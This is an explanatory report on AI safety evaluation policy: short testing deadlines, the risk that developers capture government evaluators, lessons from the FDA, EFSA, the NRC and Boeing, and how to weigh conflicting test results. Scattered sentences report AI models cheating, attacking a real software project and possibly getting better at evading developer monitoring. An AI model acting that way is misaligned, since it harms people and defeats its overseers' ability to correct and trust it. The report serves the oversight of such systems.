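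Cutting an evaluation from 90 days to 30 could make evaluators much more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose they would have a 90% chance of finding it in 90 days, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. With 30 days, their chance of missing it rises from 10% to 46% (0.1 to the power of one third). If setup takes the first ten days in both cases, it rises to 56%. Real evaluators often find the easiest problems first, so the increase might be smaller. They can also make up for lost time with more staff, but this is difficult for CAISI.

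If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides, so an overworked reviewer's delay still protects the public from a dangerous drug. An AI developer, however, is free to release its model when the American evaluation window closes. Overworked AI evaluators therefore have to find any danger and persuade someone to act before then.

Evaluators outside government have often had even less time. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. In April that year the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers of a new model less than a week, compared with months for GPT-4. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues also cite reports of developers demanding very short turnarounds, and warn that this makes it hard for evaluators to reach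 confident conclusions.

A developer sets these deadlines to suit its own launch. It can hand the model over late, change it halfway through the test or release it earlier than planned when a competitor makes an announcement. It may do any of these for ordinary commercial reasons, but it also gains if a hurried evaluator misses a problem. A regulator should ask when the evaluator received the final version and who chose the end date. If the developer caused the delay, it should not benefit from the resulting gaps in the test.

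Politicians' deadlines are less likely to favour one company, because they usually apply to everyone. But officials may choose dates to show progress rather than to fit the work. The June order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified testing process and a framework for voluntary access. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies agreed under the White House Accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

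On that schedule, the auditors will start work before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they may have to judge. Six large companies will also be hiring from the same small pool of experts in the same few weeks. They may take whoever is free, or hire people CAISI and the European AI Office had hoped to recruit. Companies can meet a political deadline like this by signing a contract on time, even if the audit that follows isn't thorough.

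### The case for deadlines

Delay also does harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that faster drug reviews saved patients up to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. If those estimates are roughly right, the deadlines did more good than harm, even though some rushed decisions were bad.

The same could be true of AI. Defenders lost a useful tool when the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline, and they would also lose if a good model waited months for an understaffed office to evaluate it. A deadline forces officials to state what they have found. Without one, they could hold back a company they disliked and never have to give a reason.

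These are good reasons to have a deadline, but they don't show that 30 days is the right one. The estimate for drugs also weighs faster treatment against a fairly well-understood number of injuries, but nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A better rule would let evaluators extend the period once, for a fixed time, if they explained in writing which test was unfinished and why it mattered. The FDA can similarly take three more months if a company submits major new information during the review.

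Testing can also continue after release. METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising for risks from misaligned models than testing one model just before launch. In its study of four developers, METR had broad enough access to drop caveats that its earlier work had needed. This approach works best for dangers that build up inside a company. It is less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

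### How to read an unfinished test

Once evaluators have ruled out cheating and faulty setup, a regulator can treat a danger much the same way whether they found it on the third day or the ninetieth. With more time, the evaluators might have found that the danger was greater, but they would seldom have overturned the finding.

Regulators should be more careful with a result that finds no dangerous capability, and should ask for the model's scores at several points during the test. If performance had levelled off over a wide range of setups and token budgets, running out of time probably made little difference. If it was still rising, as it was at the largest budget in UK AISI's network attack tests, the final score reflects only what the model achieved before the money or time ran out. If the evaluators never got to the biology tests, their report provides no evidence about the model's capabilities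 in biology.

Evaluators sometimes rely on judgment when they lack a robust measurement, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator should treat such a conclusion as an informed opinion rather than a test result. METR also pointed out that some questions can't be answered before a release. An evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to learn whether a model that seems well behaved has only got better at evading the developer's monitoring.

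A developer that handed over its model on time should not have its release blocked just because the government had too few staff to finish a test, since an unfinished test is not evidence that the model is dangerous. The regulator can ask for a short extension, borrow specialists from another agency or limit the release to trusted users while the most important test continues.

Resources can matter more than who paid. Suppose CAISI has three weeks and finds that a model can't complete a serious cyberattack, while an evaluator hired by the developer has three months and finds that it can. The regulator should believe the hired evaluator, because it had more time to look and reported a result its client would not want to hear. If the two evaluators' time and findings were swapped, the regulator should believe CAISI.

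## Can AI companies capture the government body that tests them?

AI companies have several ways to capture a government evaluator, but the public record does not show that they have done so. A public body is captured when it bends its work towards the interests of those it oversees. UK AISI and CAISI need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and they recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed how even a regulator with much stronger powers can depend on a company's own staff for vital information. Such dependence is a good reason to check a reassuring government finding, but it does not prove that the evaluator is captured.

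### How industries capture public bodies

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler challenged the idea that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

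Stigler thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on rival products and help with fixing prices. One of his examples was the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter in states where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains.

On this theory, a captured AI evaluator would not always be lenient. Established developers might welcome expensive tests that new companies could not afford, or reports that drew attention to a competitor's weaknesses.

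Capture can also work through information that only the company and the agency have. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a monopoly whose true costs Congress does not know. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the costs. It can show Congress the proof or pretend it found nothing, but it cannot fake proof. A low-cost firm earns more if Congress believes its costs are high, so it has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet.

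Firms can reward officials in ways other than bribery. In a 1988 draft of the paper, Laffont and Tirole also list the hope of a future job, personal friendships, pressure from politicians whom the industry supports, and the industry's restraint in criticising the agency publicly. These indirect rewards cost the firm more than they are worth to officials. If a benefit worth $1 to officials costs the firm $(1 + λ), and their silence is worth Δ to the firm, it can offer them a benefit worth at most Δ/(1 + λ). If Δ is $10 million and λ is 1, that is $5 million. Congress can lower this maximum by reducing Δ, the firm's stake in the agency's decision.

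An AI evaluator could please a developer in the same way, by leaving out a finding. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, and the evaluator suppresses a quarter of such findings. The chance that a dangerous model gets a clean report then doubles, from 20% to 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). A report of danger would be as credible as before, as long as the evaluator cannot invent findings.

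Officials may also favour an industry without expecting anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. He cites experiments in which people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive mistook an employee of the institution's government regulator for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

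### What counts as proof

These theories make capture easy to suspect, and people often allege it on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore propose a strict standard. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. Define the public interest in a way that others could challenge and show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
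3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Showing that an industry benefits from a regulation does not prove capture, because almost any regulation leaves somebody better off. An incriminating remark is not enough either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission, predicting that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only making a prediction. They think the best American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. Stigler wrote that it had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

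Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced both the policy and the agency. Evidence that a developer had influenced a government testing body would therefore not automatically justify closing the body or ignoring all its findings.

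The strict standard will miss some real cases of capture, as Carpenter and Moss accept. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove because officials can nearly always give respectable reasons for their beliefs. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that regulatory decisions always have more possible causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on social ties are hard to find. Failing to prove capture is therefore only modest evidence that an agency is free of it.

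### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees carry out part of its certification work. These "authorized representatives" checked on the agency's behalf that aircraft systems and designs met its requirements. They were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while working for Boeing.

The most serious failure concerned MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, documents information that the FAA did not receive.

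| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew of this evidence; investigators found no sign that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, and a representative agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
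| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |

The rules allowed some of this silence. Boeing had no duty to report the simulator result, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some representatives may also have been afraid to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

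The House committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture", and the case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for it. The public interest in safe aircraft is easy to define, and there is written evidence of Boeing's intent. Minutes of the 2013 meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". But this is evidence that Boeing misled the FAA, which it could have done without capturing the agency.

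The better evidence of capture comes from inside the FAA. The House staff found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts and sided with Boeing on safety questions, including lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman later reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

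The Transportation Department's inspector general put more emphasis on the process. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An honest official could have followed that procedure and still approved the aircraft.

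In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. In an audit, the inspector general made 14 further recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. But the audit also found that "much work remains", according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

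The MCAS redesign is a warning for AI testing because AI developers also change their products during and after an evaluation. Anthropic has promised the US government early access only to models that bring significant advances, and Anthropic will usually be the first to know whether a model does. A developer could avoid a new round of tests by describing a major change as a routine update, much as Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system. Nobody has shown that an AI company has done this.

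### Where AI evaluators depend on developers

Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's approval, whereas a developer can refuse to let UK AISI or CAISI test its next model and release it anyway. An evaluator that expects to need the developer's permission again has a reason to soften its report. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which leaves it open to capture. Their warning is about private evaluators, but it also applies to a public body with no right of access.

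A developer that refused access would also lose free testing by experts and the chance to tell customers that a government had examined its model. In the United States, it might anger an administration that buys AI and has used export controls against a developer. UK AISI's experience with Anthropic suggests that an unfavourable finding does not necessarily end a developer's cooperation. In October 2026, after reporting that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, the institute published tests of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for approved organisations, so the institute apparently still had access.

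The European AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill because it has legal powers under the AI Act. But it needs outside expertise, so it still depends on developers somewhat, through the organizations that help it. METR, for example, assists the office and would find its work much harder if developers stopped cooperating.

Free computing power can influence which tests an evaluator runs, especially one with as little money as CAISI. Anthropic's offer of computing power and technical staff after the Fable 5 dispute could make better tests possible, but it could also let the company steer CAISI towards the tests it preferred and learn what the evaluators were looking for. CAISI could reduce this risk by agreeing on a fixed amount of computing power before a test starts and letting its own staff choose the tasks.

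Governments also want other things from developers. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government as well as its evaluator. British ministers renamed UK AISI in February 2025 and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Officials who want such a partnership to succeed may not welcome a damaging report about their partner, even if the testers have no stake in the partnership.

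### Staff who move between developers and government

Government evaluators have hired senior people from the companies they test. CAISI has employed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and briefly employed Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The usual worry about this "revolving door" is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant defence secretary as warning that an officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. Kwak's broader concern includes the kinship officials may feel with lobbyists. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the officials and lobbyists who met were often similar people at different stages of their careers. AI evaluators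 may feel the same kinship with developers' researchers, who often earn much more and have greater prestige in the field.

But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may also want to impress it by finding a serious flaw that its own staff missed, at least if the company values security. A senior official who decides whether to restrict a model has a stronger incentive to be lenient than a tester who looks for ways to break it.

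Research on the revolving door is mixed. In a 1992 study of Australian nursing home inspectors, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with its difficulties and being reluctant to get tough were distinct attitudes, so an inspector could have one without the others. Moss and Carpenter likewise conclude that capture has more than one dimension. An evaluator's previous job is therefore a poor substitute for looking at how that person handles cases.

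Hiring only people with no industry experience would also create a problem, because much of the knowledge about how advanced models behave is inside the companies that build them. Laffont and Tirole note that limits on later employment are expensive when expertise is scarce. An evaluator that could not recruit from developers might escape their influence, but it might also have to accept their explanations because nobody on its staff could challenge them.

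Narrower rules would keep most of the expertise. The testing body could require recruits to sell any shares in AI developers and stay out of tests of a former employer's models for a fixed period. It could also require departing staff to wait before representing a developer to their old colleagues. These rules work better in a large team. In the European AI Office's small evaluation unit, excluding two or three specialists from a case might leave nobody to do the work.

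Former developer staff may also be unusually worried about AI, which could be why they left. Kwak notes that people who join an environmental agency often have strong views about protecting the environment, and that some critics accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups. AI evaluators could similarly be too sympathetic to nonprofits and donors who share their concerns, so a regulator should ask about those ties too.

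### Does the record show capture?

Three episodes in the United States come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, but each lacks something.

| Episode | Did policy move away from the public interest? | Did developers intend and cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing model assessments in June 2026 | Probably, since the public and other governments lost useful evidence | No published evidence; the accounts blame White House officials |
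| CAISI's public reports assess only Chinese models | Possibly, since readers learn little about the dangers of American ones | American developers benefit, but the government has its own reasons to compete with China |
| The June 2026 order allows up to 30 days of testing, after a draft that allowed 90 | Disputed: evaluators have less time, but useful models reach the public sooner | Executives objected to the draft; the White House adviser David Sacks did too |

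The shorter testing period is the strongest candidate for capture, because executives are known to have objected and got much of what they wanted. But the administration already wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, so it might have shortened the period without their objections. The change also affected the rules for testing, and is not evidence that developers altered CAISI's findings.

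The public interest is also hard to define for CAISI. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one could look for it in the laws Congress has passed. That approach suits the European AI Office, which enforces a detailed law, but works less well for CAISI, whose mission comes largely from Commerce Department officials. That mission includes protecting American technology from foreign regulation, so if it defined the public interest, helping American developers would almost never count as capture.

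Some evidence points against strong capture. The US government took Anthropic's newest models off the market, and UK AISI has reported jailbreaks of leading developers' models, as well as cheating and attacks on real people by those models. Neither fact rules out weaker influence. An evaluator could report embarrassing results but avoid the few that might make a developer stop cooperating.

Comparing how UK AISI describes similar weaknesses in closed and open-weight models could help to detect such influence. If it were repeatedly gentler about closed models, its need for access would be a plausible explanation. A regulator could also ask every government evaluator to record what changes developers request to its reports, how it responds to each request, and whether developers later refuse access. Those records could supply the evidence of intent and action that is now missing.

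## How do regulators of drugs, food and chemicals settle conflicts between experts?

Regulators of drugs, food and nuclear plants use written procedures to handle conflicts between experts. These procedures expose a disagreement and its causes well, but they do not force decision-makers to follow the better evidence. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an Alzheimer's drug despite objections from its own statisticians and an outside committee. AI testing lacks much of what makes these procedures useful, including a right to see the raw results.

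### Drugs: checking the maker's data

A drug company designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own product, so the FDA guards against biased results by asking for the data as well as the company's conclusions. An application normally includes records for individual patients, which let the agency's statisticians repeat the company's calculations, try other methods and check which patients the company left out. FDA doctors also assess the evidence. In a difficult case, the agency can call an advisory committee of outside experts, who question both the company and the agency in public and then vote. The vote is advisory, and an FDA official makes the decision. The agency publishes its reviews after an approval.

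Biogen's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, strained this procedure. Biogen stopped its trials in 2019 because the results were disappointing, then argued months later that a new analysis showed a benefit, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). The drug appeared to work in one trial, EMERGE, but not in its sister trial.

The FDA's neuroscience office strongly supported aducanumab and had helped Biogen bring it to review, according to Citeline's *Biogen’s Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review*. The agency's statisticians thought the evidence of a benefit was insufficient. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of the advisory committee recommended approval. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, the House Energy and Commerce Committee noted. The advisers thought nobody could judge the successful trial separately from the failed one.

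Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial. Across two trials, the chance that it appears to work at least once is 4.9%, but the chance that it does so both times is only 0.06%. Anyone who looks only at the successful trial will overestimate the evidence for the drug, even more so if the company chose its analysis after seeing the data.

The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval on 7 June 2021. Its advisory committee had not voted on that route, and members had considered traditional approval instead (House Oversight Committee, 2022). Accelerated approval lets the agency accept an effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, the marker was amyloid plaque in the brain.

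FDA reviewers answered the committee's criticisms at length. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that they cited data from two other experimental drugs that target amyloid. Both drugs later won full approval after their own trials, so the reviewers' theory was reasonable, but evidence that similar drugs work is a poor substitute for a second successful trial of aducanumab.

After an 18-month investigation, the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) criticised how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. According to Advisory Board (2023), a health care research firm, the main findings were that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges, and that the FDA failed to document at least 66 of the calls and emails properly. The FDA and Biogen also wrote the advisory committee's briefing document together, which the FDA had done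 with a company only nine times before. An advisory committee is supposed to give the FDA a second opinion, and that is harder when the FDA and the company have jointly written what it reads.

The approval damaged trust in the FDA. Three committee members resigned, Medicare heavily restricted payment for the drug, and Biogen stopped marketing it, Fortune (2022) reported. The FDA had final authority over whether Biogen could sell aducanumab, but Medicare decided separately whether to pay for it. The committee's public vote made it easier for others to question the approval. The FDA was less open about its contacts with Biogen. It completed an internal review of them in May 2021, but the public first saw the review when the House committees released it in December 2022.

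### Food: explaining a disagreement in public

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on food and pesticides, and national and international bodies often assess the same substances. Article 30 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) tells EFSA what to do when their conclusions conflict. Under the version in force since January 2026:

1. EFSA watches for possible conflicts with bodies that do similar work, and tries to find them early.
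2. It contacts the other body so that they can share all relevant information and identify the points in dispute.
3. The two bodies try to resolve the disagreement.
4. If they can't, they publish a joint report on the disputed issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method.
5. If the other body is an EU agency or scientific committee, EFSA also presents the report to the European Commission.

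The Commission and national governments, not EFSA, decide whether to ban a product, and they may weigh factors besides the science. If a possible harm remains uncertain, they can restrict the product provisionally while they wait for better evidence.

This procedure sometimes produces agreement. The first four conflicts in EFSA's *Cases of potential scientific divergence* (2018) were with French or German national bodies and arose between 2006 and 2014. EFSA lists three as solved. In the other, over the plastics chemical bisphenol A, EFSA and the French agency confirmed that they disagreed.

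Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, caused a much larger dispute. In 2015 EFSA and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, reached opposite conclusions about whether it causes cancer.

| | IARC, March 2015 | EFSA, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "Probably carcinogenic" | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" |
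| What it assessed | Glyphosate, and products that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Evidence | Publicly available studies | Also company studies that IARC had not assessed |
| Use of the result | Identifying possible causes of cancer | Deciding whether to approve a pesticide |

Reuters' *Scientists take sides* (2016) quotes both conclusions. Specialists told Lincoln Daily News that both were probably right in their own contexts, because a hazard is something that could cause harm, while a risk also depends on people's exposure to it. This distinction helps explain a third assessment, in which a 2016 joint meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diet, though the meeting could not rule out cancer in mice at very high doses.

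But the distinction does not fully explain the split between IARC and EFSA, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, called his agency's work a "more comprehensive hazard assessment" than IARC's first screening, according to FoodIngredientsFirst. Some scientists thought EFSA had weighed the evidence wrongly. *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (Portier et al., 2016) compared the two evaluations and defended IARC's.

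The company studies are the hardest part of the dispute. According to the Irish Examiner's *Variance in expert views on whether the herbicide glyphosate is carcinogenic*, EFSA gave this extra evidence as one reason for its different conclusion, and all but one of the experts from EU countries agreed that neither the human nor the animal data showed that glyphosate caused cancer. More evidence normally makes a conclusion more trustworthy, but most of these studies were open only to regulators, as The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen* objected, so other scientists could not check whether they supported EFSA's conclusion.

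Outsiders also found EFSA's reasoning hard to follow. BioEd Online reported that the toxicologist Andreas Kortenkamp had traced one of its statements, about whether glyphosate causes mutations, to a conference call, with no further explanation. EFSA's José Tarazona replied that the process was very transparent. IARC had less evidence but showed its reasoning more clearly, so a regulator had good reason to want each body to answer the other in writing.

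In 2015 this clause did not require EFSA or IARC to publish a joint explanation. The older wording, which EFSA reproduced in its internal procedures, required a joint document when EFSA disagreed with a national body from an EU country, which IARC is not. EFSA agreed to meet IARC in early 2016. The new wording covers any body that does similar work, although EU law cannot force an agency of the World Health Organization to co-write a report.

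The EU had already tightened its rules on company studies in 2019. Companies and European laboratories must now notify EFSA when they start a study to support an application, including its scope, the laboratory and the planned dates. If a company leaves a notified study out of its application without a valid reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid. The company can resubmit, but EFSA waits six months after receiving all the studies before it starts its assessment. This makes it hard for a company to submit only the studies whose results it likes. In a serious controversy, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission new studies to check the evidence. EFSA's scientific panels decide by majority and must record minority opinions.

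Glyphosate remains in dispute. A citizens' initiative demanded a ban in 2017, but the European Commission refused and renewed the approval that year, then again in 2023 until 2033. *A Toxic Relationship?*, on European Law Blog, reports that on 4 November 2026 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the campaign group Antidote Europe to the Commission's refusal to review the latest renewal. Another group's challenge was still undecided at the end of October, a delay that Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate* (2026) criticises. A year earlier the same court had ruled that the Commission may not routinely extend pesticide approvals while assessments are late, according to info3's *Aurelia-Stiftung zieht vor EU-Gericht*.

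The US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in June 2026 that users cannot sue Roundup's maker under state law for leaving a cancer warning off the label, according to Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?*. The ruling does not settle whether glyphosate, the ingredient at issue, causes cancer.

The published evidence has also become weaker. In late 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because of evidence that employees of Monsanto, then Roundup's maker, helped write it without credit. After such a retraction, a regulator with the original studies can still assess them, while someone who relied on the review has to start again.

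### Nuclear power: letting staff dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal procedure for employees who think their own agency has made a mistake. A directive that the NRC (2023) issued to its staff sets out the steps:

1. An employee or contractor files a form that describes the agency's position, the objection to it, its importance for safety and the consequences of ignoring it.
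2. A programme manager screens the form and may first try to settle the matter informally.
3. The agency sets up a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list that the dissenter can supply. As far as possible, members should not have helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the dissenter, investigates and writes a report. It should not consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives.
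5. A senior manager decides the case and explains why. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
6. An employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, the commissioners. A contractor cannot.

After the case closes, the dissenter can ask the agency to publish the file, but managers decide what to release. A separate procedure lets staff object to a draft before it becomes the agency's position.

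A case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona tested these rules in 2017. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment if the plant loses outside electricity, exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with a single generator. The NRC extended that to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager responsible for inspectors at the plant, filed two dissents.

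Most but not all of the panel's members supported the approvals. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the panel also made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett. For the first approval, NRC staff had not independently checked the owner's risk calculations, which assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service. Staff also had not explained why they ignored the agency's guidance not to review requests for more than 14 days.

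Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, could not understand how the panel found so many faults and still sided with management. The two conclusions are compatible, since officials can document a safe decision badly. But Lochbaum also pointed out that managers had chosen three of the panel's four members, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt its independence.

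In a letter to Lochbaum, the NRC (2017) defended the approvals. The agency had been about to refuse a similar request from another plant, D.C. Cook, and the panel saw no clear difference between the two cases. The NRC replied that Palo Verde's owner had found the cause of the failure and shown that the second generator did not share it, while Cook's owner had not. The NRC accepted that it should have documented its reasoning more clearly, and it adopted several of the panel's recommendations. One of the officials who reviewed the letter formally objected to it.

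Pruett's dissents improved the agency's guidance, but the manager ruled on them too late to affect the reactor. The NRC had approved the 62-day period on 4 January 2017, and the ruling came on 28 June. The panel reviewing a dissent about the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi also finished late, delivering its report ten weeks after the target date. According to the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-009*, the panel kept the agency's rating of a safety failure as very minor but agreed that staff had not fully followed their own process. Dissenters do sometimes persuade a panel, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two such cases.

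The effect on trust is mixed. The NRC (2014) counted 28 of these dissents since 2004 and reported that most staff would be willing to file one, although some worried about negative consequences. Publishing the Palo Verde file let a critic compare the panel's reasoning with its conclusion. The file did not persuade him, but he could point to specific faults, and the agency had to answer them.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a dissent from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency will rank cases by importance to safety and let reviewers work on them full time. Mike King, the NRC's top manager, said reviews would be just as thorough. The agency had tried the faster process only twice, both times on objections to drafts, so it is too early to know whether a panel could properly examine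 a case like Palo Verde in a month.

### What AI testing lacks

AI regulators could copy the forms and panels quickly, but they would still lack several conditions that these procedures depend on.

The FDA's statisticians could challenge Biogen because they had patient data from both trials. UK AISI and CAISI can't demand a developer's transcripts or the results of its unpublished tests, so if a government test contradicts a developer's system card, the government evaluator may have only the developer's summary to compare with its own data. The European AI Office has the legal power to ask for more than the summary.

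A regulator also needs to know which tests took place. Nobody keeps a general register of AI evaluations like EFSA's register of company studies, so a developer could commission several evaluations and publish only the most reassuring one. A register would not need to reveal dangerous details, since EFSA asks for little more than a study's title, scope, laboratory and dates.

Experts on drugs and pesticides largely agree on how to design trials and animal studies. This makes it easier to compare results from different laboratories, though it did not prevent the dispute over glyphosate. AI evaluators do not yet agree on methods, and a model can change within weeks, while a drug's molecule stays the same for years.

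Time is a more serious problem. The US government's voluntary testing period for AI lasts up to 30 days. The NRC's new upper target for deciding a dissent is 21 business days, or about 29 calendar days, so deciding one that an evaluator filed on the first day might take almost the whole period. At the NRC's old pace, the developer could release and replace the model before anyone decided the case.

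Drug and pesticide companies also have a reason to hand over data and answer questions quickly, because they generally can't sell a new product until the regulator approves it. AI developers in Britain and the United States seldom face that pressure.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether government evaluators disagree among themselves. If any of CAISI's researchers objected to the restrictions on Fable 5, no published file records their reasons or the Commerce Department's answer.

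Evaluators with access to an AI model can often repeat a test in days or weeks, whereas another trial of aducanumab would have taken years. UK AISI and Anthropic repeated a test after the Mythos 5 incident and published reports that made clear where they disagreed. That came close to what Article 30 requires of EFSA, but it happened only because both organisations chose to cooperate.

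## How can a regulator weigh two conflicting findings?

A regulator should first try to resolve the conflict, because further checks often find an ordinary cause. If the evaluators still disagree, the regulator can estimate how likely each finding would be if the model were dangerous and if it were not, then combine the evidence from both findings. A demonstrated ability usually counts for more than a failure to find one. When a missed danger would do much more harm than a false alarm, one credible report of danger can justify action even if the model is probably safe. Nobody knows evaluators' error rates precisely, but rough ranges are often enough for a decision.

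### Before weighing anything

The regulator can take four steps, in this order:

1. Write down one claim that both evaluators agree they tested, for example that this build, with its safeguards off and 100 million tokens, can complete a certain network attack in at least one attempt in ten. If they can't agree on a claim, they probably answered different questions, and both findings may be right.
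2. Have the evaluators exchange their methods, raw outputs and transcripts, in confidence if necessary.
3. Choose the test whose result would change the decision, and have the evaluators rerun it together. They should fix the number of attempts, the token budget and the grading rules beforehand.
4. Weigh whatever disagreement remains.

Raw outputs can expose errors that a score hides. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a multiple-choice cybersecurity benchmark. SecEval's settings allowed five tokens of output, but the service running the model required at least 16, so all 2,189 questions produced an error message instead of an answer. The grading program searched those messages for the letters A to D and counted the occasional match as correct. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Reading a single transcript would reveal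 the fault, which someone comparing only the two scores might mistake for bias.

The evaluators should also grade some of each other's transcripts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four grading methods to the same 2,160 runs by AI agents. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge gave the same verdict on only 48.8% of runs for one combination of model and task, and on 68.3% for the combination where they agreed most. Yet the AI judge repeated its own verdict at least 96.5% of the time when rerun, so an evaluator who checked it only by running it twice would have missed the disagreement.

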